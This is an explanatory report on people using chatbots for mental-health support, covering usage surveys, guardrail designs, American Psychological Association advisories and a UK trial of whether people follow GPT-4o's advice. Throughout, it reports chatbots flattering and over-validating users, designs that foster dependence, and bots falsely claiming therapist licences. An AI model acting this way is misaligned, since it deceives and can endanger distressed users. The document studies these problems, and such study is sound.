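# Chatbots for mental-health support: persuasion, crisis safeguards and the guidance of professional psychology bodies

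## What people use for mental-health support, and who oversees it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with its user in text or speech. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots, which companies sell for any task from drafting a letter to correcting code and did not build to give mental-health care. Many people still seek their help with low mood, panic, family quarrels and sometimes thoughts of suicide, although no clinician supervises the programs. Professional psychology bodies have responded with warnings, surveys and guidance. Their recurring concerns are that people will act on a chatbot's advice when much is at stake, and that protection in a crisis varies between products, between ways of accessing a model, and between the start and end of a long conversation.

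### How many people, and why

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used an AI chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025. GAO did not run its own survey, but its figure matches one in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). That study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 young people in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used chatbots this way, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. About the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. A similar survey a year earlier had put chatbot use at 13.1%, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a release from RAND, the research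 organisation where McBain works.

Of the young people who used chatbots this way, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody. About 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND adds that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users (sycophancy) more than the quality of the advice. These percentages are based on roughly two hundred users, so they are less precise than the headline figure.

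The 19.2% figure comes from a broad question about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which could include a bad day at school. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a much lower figure for England, where only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary-school students said they used chatbots for mental-health support. Age explains some of the gap, since McBain and colleagues found far higher odds of use at 18 to 21 than at 12 to 14. Wording probably explains more, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may not think of that as mental-health support. Nearly all the English users were also getting help from friends, family or services. This is compatible with the secrecy about chatbot use among American users, because a person can tell a friend about a problem without mentioning the chatbot.

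KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those under 30 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports 24% in a representative sample of 2,000 adults, but did not limit use to the past year. British figures are higher. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a Censuswide poll for the charity Mental Health UK, in which use was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (64%) and more common among men (42%) than women (33%). The charity suggested that AI might be reaching men who would otherwise go without help. This interpretation needs caution because McBain and colleagues found that, among young Americans, females had roughly twice the odds of use that males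 had.

These surveys count people regardless of their mental state, whereas *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, by Dorit Hadar Shoval, a psychologist at Tel-Hai in northern Israel, and colleagues, examined who turns to chatbots when distress is high. Of the 584 adults in the study, all of whom already used generative AI, 29.3% had sought emotional support or coping advice from it. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%, and distress was the strongest predictor of use. People who tend to keep others at a distance used chatbots less, even when distressed, which does not fit well with the idea that chatbots mainly serve those who avoid human closeness. Gawel (2026) reported the study to American psychiatrists in November under the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, which could be misread as a third of all adults, a larger group. *Каждый третий пользователь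 обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, notes that a single conversation was enough to count as use and that the researchers did not measure whether the chatbot helped or harmed.

Professional bodies tend to begin their explanation of why people use chatbots for mental-health support with the shortage of care. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) points to a lack of providers, an insurance system that gives providers reasons not to accept insured patients, and the software's low cost and easy access. Data cited in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* confirm the shortage. In World Health Organization surveys, between 35.5% and 50.3% of serious cases in high-income countries had gone without treatment for a year, and a federal projection estimates that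 the United States will be short of nearly 99,800 psychologists by 2038.

Users cite convenience most often. In KFF's poll, which asked about physical and mental health together, 65% of users gave quick, immediate information or support as a major reason, compared with 19% who named the cost of seeing a provider and 18% who named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Lack of access matters more for some groups: 38% of users under 30 cited the lack of a provider or appointment, and uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health (30% against 14%). In the Mental Health UK poll, as reported by Healthcare Management, 41% cited ease of access, while 24% cited long waiting times and 24% cited discomfort about talking to friends or family. The answer about discomfort is the poll's closest measure of stigma.

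In a survey for the charity Mind, three in five users had turned to a chatbot instead of formal support such as a GP or talking therapy. Within that group, 31% preferred the AI, while 18% could not get formal support. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports on former users of that tool. Among the 157 who now used general-purpose AI, 78.3% chose it for instant access, 73.9% for cost and 19.1% for privacy. Nearly a third of those who described its role in their lives called it their main source of support.

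### How a chatbot produces a reply

The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes a chatbot as the user's access point to a large language model. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, comparing its predictions with the words that actually followed and adjusting its internal numbers to make those words more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but its advice is erratic. In a second round of training, raters choose the better of alternative replies, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of reply that raters prefer. Raters like warmth and agreement, which is one source of sycophancy.

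The company also places standing instructions before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. These cover the assistant's purpose, its tone and how to respond if someone mentions suicide. The model then builds its reply piece by piece, picking each piece with some randomness from the likelier continuations of the text so far. Two people who type the same sentence can therefore get different answers, and a small change of wording can also change the answer. The process doesn't check the reply against the person's medical history or circumstances unless someone has included them in the text. GAO notes that replies can sound confident and still be inaccurate, and that neither general-purpose chatbots nor those made for mental health have a professional's clinical judgment.

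### Products that look alike and differ in law

Besides general-purpose chatbots, app stores carry thousands of wellness apps, which are meant to help with stress, mood or well-being but make no medical claims. Many contain no AI, such as breathing timers, mood diaries, recorded meditations and scripted chatbots that only use lines a person wrote in advance. Others use a language model and can produce sentences that nobody at the company has read.

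A purpose-built chatbot is one that its maker designed for mental-health support. GAO's examples of such support include teaching people about mental health, leading breathing or therapeutic exercises, and offering help between appointments. Developers say they train these chatbots on mental-health data and therapeutic techniques. A purpose-built chatbot's legal status depends on what its maker claims. If the maker promises only better well-being, the chatbot is usually a wellness app, but if the maker claims it treats depression, it is a medical device, and a regulator can ask for evidence before it goes on sale. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised no chatbot for mental-health care.

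Users can learn very little from a chatbot's label. Stanford SPIRALS found a persona named "Licensed trauma therapist" on Character.AI, which also offers fictional companions. Privacy protection also depends on the setting. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary-care clinicians, explains that AI tools inside a hospital's own systems typically fall under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, while those that patients find for themselves are generally unregulated and may have fewer safeguards. The guide gives the example of a 27-year-old paralegal with an anxiety disorder who could not find a therapist she could work with. She began talking to a chatbot on a friend's recommendation and came to depend on it through the working day.

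### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop or change a harmful reply. It can be placed in any of five locations, and the location determines who controls it and which users go without it.

The deepest safeguard is the model's training. Developers can include examples of people in distress together with good replies, so that the model tends to respond well wherever it runs, though it can still fail on phrasings the examples did not cover. Standing instructions are cheaper and quicker to change, but they are also easier to lose, because another company that builds the model into its own product through developer access (an API) writes its own instructions, or none.

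A separate filter is a second program that scores the user's message, the draft reply or both for danger. If the score passes a set threshold, the filter can block the reply, substitute a prepared one or raise an alarm. Because acute danger is rare, most of the conversations that even an accurate filter flags can be false alarms. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve someone in acute danger, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 people in danger and 999 who are not, and miss five who are. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people in danger.

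A company can also build safeguards into the app around the model, such as age checks, a crisis-line button, prompts to take a break after a long session and alerts to parents. Someone who uses the same model through another company's product gets these only if that company has built them too. The last safeguard is human review, in which trained staff read conversations that a filter has flagged and decide whether to step in. Reviewers bring judgment the software lacks, but every false alarm adds to the cost, and strangers read what users may have thought was private.

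### What a clinician does

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) defines a mental-health crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state of severe distress or heightened risk that may call for urgent help. Clinicians diagnose a disorder, by contrast, from a pattern of symptoms over time. A person can be in crisis without a diagnosis, and most people with depression are not in crisis on most days. The paper's six kinds of crisis are suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and dangerous risk-taking.

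A clinician who suspects that someone may be suicidal asks directly whether the person has thought about ending their life, and how often. The clinician also asks whether the person has a plan, whether and when they intend to act on it, and whether they could get hold of what it requires. Other questions cover earlier attempts, alcohol and drugs, recent losses, and what has kept the person going so far. The clinician considers the answers together, because a passing wish not to wake up, with no plan and no intent, calls for a different response from a plan with a date. Many services use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a graded set of such questions. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, clinicians widely regard it as a global standard.

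The clinician and the person then write a safety plan. It lists the person's warning signs, things they can do alone to get through a crisis, people and places that offer company, people to ask for help, professionals and crisis lines to call, and ways to keep anything they might use to harm themselves out of reach. If the danger is high, the clinician involves a relative, a crisis team or an ambulance, sometimes against the person's wishes. Someone checks on the person afterwards.

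A formal assessment happens at an appointment and depends on what the person chooses to disclose, but their worst moment may come at three in the morning. A chatbot is available then and can ask the same questions. However, it cannot see the person's face or be in the room with them, and unless its maker has arranged for escalation (a handover to a human), it can only recommend a call that the person may not make.

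### Who can compel what

Three kinds of body oversee mental-health care, and their powers have different limits. A professional body, such as the American Psychological Association or the British Psychological Society, sets standards for its members and advises the public. It can expel a psychologist who breaks its code. It has no legal power over software companies, so it publishes advice and lobbies those who have it. The American Medical Association is in the same position. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, its chief executive, John Whyte, asks Congress to act.

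In the United States, each state's licensing board has legal authority over people who practise as psychologists. It decides who may practise in the state, investigates complaints, and can revoke a licence or pursue someone who practises without one. A chatbot has no licence for a board to revoke. Whether its conversations count as unlicensed practice by the company behind it depends on the wording of the state's statute.

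Product regulators, such as the FDA or Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, can demand evidence, keep a device off the market and force a maker to withdraw it. Their authority generally depends on what the maker says the product is for, and makers of general-purpose chatbots don't claim that their products treat anyone. As a result, all three kinds of overseer have the least control over the product that the most people in distress use. The professional bodies, which had the least power to begin with, have had to rely on giving advice.

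## The American Psychological Association's advisory and what followed

The American Psychological Association has no authority over software companies, so in December 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive business practices, and urged it to investigate chatbot companies. According to the news site Futurism, two lawsuits prompted the letter, one from Florida that October and one from Texas in December. Both concerned minors who had used Character.AI. Harris (2025) describes the Florida case, in which a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after talking to a bot that claimed to be a licensed therapist.

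Deception law suited the complaint because the FTC, unlike the FDA, can act against any company that misleads its customers, whatever its product is for. A false claim to hold a licence is also easy to prove. But a complaint about false credentials does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that never claims a licence, however badly it responds to someone in distress.

Evans widened the complaint in February 2025, when he told an FTC panel that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, but programmed to reinforce a user's thinking, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others (Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). Character.AI replied that it had added safety features, including a disclaimer on any character labelled as a psychologist, therapist or doctor (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Psychologists sound alarm over AI 'therapists'*). A disclaimer partly answers the charge of deception, but it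 doesn't make the character more likely to disagree with its user.

The FTC would not discuss its contacts with the association. In September 2025, it opened an inquiry into AI companions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to hand over information without first accusing them of wrongdoing. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the death of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, a more recent case than those in the association's letter. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the inquiry.

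### The advisory of November 2025

A panel of fifteen experts, most of them academics, advised the American Psychological Association on its health advisory. The advisory covers far more than false credentials. It applies to products that consumers choose, whether or not a clinician is involved. It excludes ordinary video appointments, wearable devices, FDA-regulated digital treatments, and software that helps clinicians with paperwork or decisions.

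The association sorts the remaining products into general-purpose chatbots, wellness apps that use generative AI, and wellness apps without AI. The advisory covers all of them if people use them for mental-health support, whatever their makers intended. *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a response from the Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, treats the gap between intended and actual use as central to the risks.

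The eight recommendations ask different things of different people:

| Recommendation | Users and families | Clinicians | Developers | Lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy | Learn how a chatbot differs from a licensed provider; tell the provider which tools they use | Ask patients about their use and agree on safer uses that fit the treatment plan | State clearly that the product is AI and cannot replace care; involve psychologists in safety work | Set standards for each kind of product; close gaps in FDA oversight |
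| Prevent unhealthy dependence | Watch for signs such as hiding use or preferring the chatbot to people | Help patients set limits on how and when they use it | Prompt breaks, limit memory, reduce human-like features, interrupt harmful conversations | No specific request |
| Protect privacy | Check settings, leave out identifying details, request deletion | Explain what is safe to share | Disclose what they collect, store, share and use for training | Make the most protective settings the default; ban the sale of personal data from AI conversations |
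| Protect users from misrepresentation, misinformation and bias | Remember that AI cannot diagnose or treat and can invent facts | Warn patients about bias and about bots that call themselves therapists | Block false credentials; undergo independent audits before release | Outlaw posing as a licensed professional; require disclosure of the main training sources |
| Safeguard children and vulnerable people | No specific request | Screen for risks linked to a patient's condition | Limit sycophancy; build and test escalation to human crisis services | Require independent testing of systems that children can reach |
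| Teach AI literacy | Parents and teachers: discuss how chatbots work and where they fail | Learn about the apps patients use and the research behind them | Explain what the product is for, without claims that go beyond the science | Fund curricula and public education |
| Fund rigorous research | No specific request | No specific request | Give independent researchers access to data | Pay for research and mandate access |
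| Do not let AI distract from repairing the care system | Campaign for affordable care; distrust unproven claims to treat | Training bodies: teach clinicians about AI | Improve existing tools before making more chatbots | Fund the workforce, widen insurance coverage, support tools that assist clinicians |

The association makes its most demanding requests of developers and lawmakers, whom it cannot compel. Some of its remedies have drawbacks. A chatbot with limited memory is less likely to feel like a lasting companion, but also less able to detect that someone has been getting worse for three weeks. Users who leave out sensitive details protect their privacy but will probably get more generic advice.

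### The reasoning behind it

The association's case against using a chatbot as a therapist begins with the therapeutic alliance, the trusting relationship between patient and clinician. Research has found that this relationship is one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment. A chatbot can make a user feel understood, but the relationship is one-sided. Many chatbots also tend to validate what a user says, while a clinician chooses when to support a patient and when to challenge them. The user may therefore feel the trust that normally accompanies good treatment without receiving that treatment.

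The relationship between user and chatbot is one-sided, but the user may still benefit from it, as people do from self-help books. Trials need to test whether a felt bond with software predicts recovery, as a bond with a clinician does. The association concedes that some studies have found signs of a digital alliance and that more research is needed. Its argument about the lack of challenge is stronger, since a patient with a distorted belief may need someone to question it. The association cites research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

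The association also says that developers often design language models to maximize engagement, and compares the result to the endless scroll of a social-media feed. It argues that avatars, warm replies and flattery encourage people to treat the software as a person and disclose more to it. If the chatbot then affirms an unhealthy thought, the user feels better and returns, and the thought becomes more firmly established.

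The advisory attributes this pressure to the models' "core architecture", which blurs the difference between the effects of training and product decisions. Sycophancy can come from raters' preferences in training, even if nobody set out to keep users talking. Memory, avatars and reminders to come back are product decisions, which a company can reverse without retraining the model. Prompts to take a break and shorter memory address those decisions, but they will do little about a model that agrees too readily in its first reply.

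The argument about misrepresentation is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a product's claims. Some products claim to offer therapy, hold a licence or have training in a particular method. The association points out that "therapist" is an unregulated term in most American states, so a bot that uses the word may not break any rule about professional titles. It therefore wants lawmakers to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, such as psychologists, physicians and lawyers.

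The advisory's opening list of risks covers "unreliable crisis management" in two sentences, its shortest entry. The association says these tools have a limited and unpredictable ability to manage a user in crisis, and warns that relying solely on an app in an emergency can be dangerous. Elsewhere it notes that chatbots work mainly from text or speech and miss much of what a clinician would notice, such as posture and facial expression. It asks developers for tested escalation routes, including immediate contact details for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American national helpline. The advisory does not specify how often a system may miss a person at risk or how many false alarms are acceptable, so companies offering very different levels of protection could all claim to comply.

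The advisory contains little about whether people act on a chatbot's advice. The association writes that it is unclear what patients would do if a chatbot and their clinician gave conflicting advice. This matters because bad advice does most of its harm when someone follows it.

### Kinder words for purpose-built tools

The association is more positive about products designed for mental health. It cites preliminary studies that link some of them to lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, and others that found improvements in quitting smoking, taking medication as prescribed and relationship quality. None of these studies covered general-purpose chatbots, and the association says existing research methods do not support strong conclusions about them. It says products such as ChatGPT and Character.AI have little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release.

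The association finds a lack of large, high-quality trials even for purpose-built tools. It wants researchers to move beyond wait-list controls, in which one group gets the tool and the other gets nothing until the study ends. Such a trial can show that a tool works better than waiting, but not that it works as well as existing treatment.

Despite this difference in evidence, the main rule for every product is that it may supplement an ongoing relationship with a clinician but should not replace one. Evans said more bluntly in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that psychologists did not oppose building on the technology, but that nothing then on the market had the necessary expertise and safety.

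### What 1,242 psychologists reported

In June 2026 the association published a survey of how AI comes up in treatment. It used state licensing lists and its own membership database to recruit psychologists with doctorates who were treating patients (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*). It emailed 22,455 people between 9 and 26 April and sent up to five reminders. After it removed duplicates and bounced addresses, 19,727 people remained, of whom 1,242 (6.3%) completed the survey.

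Of these, 77% had patients who had talked to them about using AI for mental health. According to the association's release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 39% had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who treated it as an additional mental-health professional. Fewer had patients who used chatbots for friendship (22%) or intimate relationships (13%).

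Of the psychologists surveyed, 97% agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% agreed that they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) adds that 93% were concerned about the effect of AI companionship on users' social lives. Yet 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional was available.

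These numbers are easy to misread because they count psychologists, not patients. A psychologist with forty patients is included in the 77% if just one of them mentions ChatGPT. If every psychologist had forty patients, and each patient independently had a 3.6% chance of raising the subject, about 77% of psychologists would have heard about it from at least one patient. The true share of patients could be much higher than 3.6%, but the 77% figure is not enough to determine it.

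The 97% figure has a different weakness. The statement was that chatbots *may* reinforce harmful patterns, and a clinician can agree with that after seeing one case or none. The psychologists' observations from practice are more informative. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% reported patients feeling supported or validated, 41% reported patients using them to reinforce healthy coping skills, 36% reported patients becoming dependent, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. Clinicians' observations can reveal a rare harm early, but they cannot establish how common it is or what caused it. For example, someone who is already becoming delusional may start talking to a chatbot because of the illness, and the conversations may then make the illness worse.

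The low response rate makes all the percentages less certain. With 1,242 respondents, random sampling error would be about three percentage points either way if the people who replied resembled those who did not. But psychologists with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer. Dolan reports that 79% of those who used AI at work at least monthly thought it would make professionals more effective, and that psychologists within ten years of their doctorate were less likely than older colleagues to think AI could be safe in clinical settings.

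Psychologists also cannot report on conversations they never hear about. Most of the young users in the RAND survey had told nobody, and many users have no psychologist to tell. The survey of psychologists is therefore good evidence that AI has entered ordinary therapy and that the clinicians who replied are worried about it, but much weaker evidence of how chatbot users in general are faring.

Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors with a separate professional body, have shown similar caution. The American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 members in the United States and Canada. It found that 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental-health apps, 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots, and 23% were unsure how the risks compared with the benefits.

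### From warning to instructions

The association released a guide alongside its survey. It advises patients to check any mental-health information with a practitioner, ask for strategies that match research-backed therapies, and tell the chatbot to challenge their thinking. It also advises them not to let chatbot use crowd out sleep, work or time with other people. Scientific American adds that hidden assumptions in a question can shape the answer, and that users should be sceptical if a chatbot suggests pulling away from real relationships.

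*APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, a summary by the international digital mental-health network eMHIC, lists organising one's thoughts and preparing for an appointment among the suitable uses. The guide advises against relying on AI for diagnosis, interpreting a psychological assessment, major life decisions or support in a crisis.

These distinctions are sensible, but a user may not know which kind of conversation they are having. Someone might begin by preparing for a difficult talk with their husband and, an hour later, be asking whether to leave him. The advice to ask the chatbot to disagree also depends on users remembering it when they are upset. In the study that Gawel reported, use was most common among people in severe distress, who may be least able to do this. The association calls its suggestions evidence-based, but its release includes no results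 showing that people who follow them do better.

The APA's later advice to clinicians, *Discussing AI use in therapy*, builds on *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026). Sentio, a training organisation for therapists whose own research features in the advice, sets out the advice's four steps. The clinician first asks every patient about AI, ideally at intake, and makes clear that many people use it. Next, the clinician finds out what the chatbot does for the patient, who may treat it as a confidant, a journal or a relationship coach. With the patient's permission, the clinician then asks whether any replies were unhelpful or made the patient feel worse, and discusses the risks. Finally, the clinician invites the patient to bring chatbot conversations to later sessions and helps them write prompts that question unhelpful thinking.

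Asking first matters because patients seldom volunteer the information. Sentio found that some are ashamed, but more often they do not realize their therapist would want to know. Their answers can be clinically useful. In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Vaile Wright, who leads health-care innovation at the association, gives the example of a patient who talks to a chatbot about their marriage to avoid talking to their spouse. Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, adds that people may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they have kept from their therapist.

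epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), from a reference service for clinicians, calls the guide the field's first attempt to give patients usable rules instead of blanket warnings. That exaggerates the break with the past. The advisory had already told users how to spot over-reliance and protect their data, and had asked clinicians to discuss safer use with patients. What changed was the emphasis and the intended reader. The 2024 letter asked a regulator to investigate companies, whereas the 2026 guide assumes that people will go on using chatbots and tries to help them do it with less risk.

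The association has nevertheless continued its warnings. It still does not recommend general-purpose chatbots for psychological treatment, and its magazine article *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (September 2026) describes psychologists pressing for safeguards for vulnerable users. The association has also begun a "digital badge" programme that rates the scientific backing and privacy protections of digital mental-health tools.

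Advice that combines permission with warning can become unclear as others adapt it. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* offers students "harm reduction" tips, a term from drug policy for making a risky activity safer without demanding that people stop. The university does not recommend AI for emotional support but says it can help with general guidance one might seek from a friend. A student who has just been through a break-up could reasonably wonder which kind of help they are seeking.

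### A cheaper rival

The American Psychological Association tells the public not to substitute chatbots for a professional, and asks lawmakers to widen insurance coverage and fund the mental-health workforce. Psychologists earn their living from a service that chatbots imitate for little or no money, so the association's members would gain if the public and lawmakers did as it asks. Readers therefore have good reason to examine its claims carefully.

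Groups that do not sell therapy have made some of the same complaints. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025) announced a filing by a coalition of consumer, disability, labour and digital-rights organisations. The coalition asked the FTC, and the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of every state, to act against chatbots that pose as mental-health professionals. The American Medical Association's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* describes similar demands, including a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as licensed clinicians, but this support is less persuasive because physicians also have a profession to protect.

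The public is also wary. The Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found more pessimism than optimism, and younger adults largely shared the pessimism. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of the 3,488 adults in the survey thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the reverse. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. This suggests that people other than therapists share the association's worries, but it is weak evidence that the worries are correct, because many respondents probably formed their views from news coverage that featured psychologists prominently.

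The shortage of psychologists further weakens the charge of self-interest. A profession with long waiting lists has little immediate need to drive away a free competitor, and an association that wanted to suppress the technology would be unlikely to praise purpose-built tools or set up a scheme to rate them. Self-interest could still influence which uses of chatbots the association accepts. Its rule that a chatbot should only ever supplement a clinician deserves the closest scrutiny, because the rule protects members' work and there are few trials that could test it. Outsiders can check the claims about false licences and poor crisis handling by using the products, without having to trust the association.

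### People with no therapist to ask

The objection about access is harder to answer. Wysa's *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026) argues that for many people the choice is between AI and no support at all. Wysa, which sells a mental-health chatbot, offers no trial results for its conclusion that responsible AI appears better than nothing. But many people do face that choice. KFF found that uninsured adults are especially likely to use AI for mental health, and telling them to check its advice with a practitioner assumes that they have one.

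In its advisory, the association accepts that chatbots can get round stigma, cost and mistrust of health services, and that for some young people in unsafe homes they may be the only private outlet. It argues that such users face a greater risk of dependence because they have nowhere else to go, and that they should not bear the burden of navigating unregulated products. It calls for repairing the care system and regulating the products.

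That may well be the right policy, but it will take years, and people who are struggling need advice they can use now. Parts of the patient guide provide it. A person without a clinician can still limit their time with a chatbot, ask it for opposing views and avoid making it their only support in a crisis. The 988 line is free and does not require insurance.

For people who would otherwise get no care, the most useful trials would compare a chatbot with no treatment, provided they also count harms, because that comparison is closer to the choice these people face. The association wants to prioritise trials against existing treatment, which are the better test for patients who could have either. Its own list of questions for researchers includes whether AI can safely and effectively support patients on long waiting lists.

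## Do people act on a chatbot's personal advice? The UK trial

The American Psychological Association warned the public against relying on chatbots, but it had little evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In July 2025, 2,302 British adults each had one conversation with GPT-4o, then among the most popular consumer models, and reported two to three weeks later what they had done about its advice.

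### One conversation, nine conditions

Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered sixteen questions on that subject. The health questions, for example, covered sleep, low mood and alcohol. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute text conversation.

In eight of the conditions, the model's standing instructions told it to help with a personal problem. These instructions varied in three ways, with two options for each, and each condition used a different combination. The model had either a long list of safety rules, such as checking whether advice might be unsuitable and referring people to experts, or only a brief instruction to keep the user safe. It was told to offer either specific, practical steps or any advice a good friend might give. It also either received the participant's demographic details and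 questionnaire scores or did not.

People in the ninth condition, the control group, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. They also got advice, because chatbots tend to offer suggestions on any subject. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, and drop-out rates were similar across conditions, so drop-out is unlikely to explain the results.

### What the 16 points mean

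At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People were assigned to groups at random, so the gap of about 16 percentage points can be attributed to the advice conditions. Luettgau and colleagues also describe this gap as a 27% increase relative to the control group's rate. The 75.6% is not the share of people the chatbot caused to act, since most of the control group also reported following suggestions.

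Even the 16 points need careful reading, because people often confuse trust, compliance and persuasion. Trust is a judgement that an adviser is competent and honest. Compliance is doing what the adviser recommended. Persuasion is a change in belief or behaviour that the conversation caused. Someone who already meant to see a doctor, and does so after a chatbot recommends it, has complied without being persuaded.

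The trial measured compliance. People were more likely to report following advice after a conversation about a personal problem than after one about a hobby. The trial does not show how many would have taken the same steps without the chatbot, because everyone who named a problem also received advice. To measure persuasion, researchers could ask all participants to describe a problem, record the chatbot's recommendations for each, show only half of the participants their recommendations, and later check who had carried them out.

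The results also depend on self-reports. Some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it, and others may have misremembered. The researchers recorded each answer as yes or no, so someone who tried one breathing exercise could count the same as someone who left a job. People may also underestimate a chatbot's influence. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chatbot histories. Many donors had not realised how often they used a chatbot as an authority on personal questions, and were unhappy to learn this from the analysis.

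Of the three instructions the UK researchers varied, only personal information made a reliable difference, raising the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This is probably because the model could suggest things that suited the person's circumstances. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger with a commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation, though their trial did not test this.

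Younger people, religious believers and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice, as were people who found it surprising. The researchers did not vary any of these factors, so the factors may not be what led people to follow it. Overall sycophancy in the model's replies had no clear link with whether people followed the advice, but a later, exploratory analysis did find a link with flattery.

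### Serious problems and consequential advice

People followed the chatbot's advice most often on problems of middling severity and least often on problems of very high severity, where the rate was still 62%. The researchers measured severity by combining each participant's own rating with one that GPT-4o, the same model that had given the advice, produced from the transcript.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate the stakes of the advice, separately from the severity of the problem. It identified the most important recommendation in each conversation and rated how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to what they stand to lose, so developers should build in protection rather than rely on users to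 be cautious.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. Participants were estimated to be slightly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and the range of uncertainty only just included zero, so a modest decline remains quite possible. Most participants brought fairly low-stakes issues, and very consequential advice was uncommon. The researchers also did not assign the stakes at random, which would have been hard to justify ethically, so people who received drastic advice may have asked for it after already half deciding. The trial does rule out the assumption that people ignore chatbots once a matter becomes serious.

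### Harmful replies and the filter that caught them

A separate filter checked each of GPT-4o's replies for harmful advice before the participant saw it. If the filter flagged a reply, GPT-4o generated another. The filter was a small model that the researchers had trained on about 6,300 examples graded by doctors, therapists, counsellors and career coaches.

The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages, about one in 1,100, contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one. This is a low rate for everyday questions, but it may leave out some harmful replies, because the researchers read only those the filter had flagged. The professionals who graded the training examples also showed only slight to fair agreement, even though the researchers discarded the least consistent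 grades before training, and a program trained on those grades can't resolve the disagreement over which advice is harmful.

The long list of safety rules did not lower the rate of harmful replies, so companies should not assume that adding a few paragraphs to a chatbot's instructions will make it safe. But this is weak evidence that such instructions never work. Harmful replies were so rare that the trial could have missed a sizeable difference, and the model without the long list was still told to keep the user safe.

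### No lasting gain in well-being

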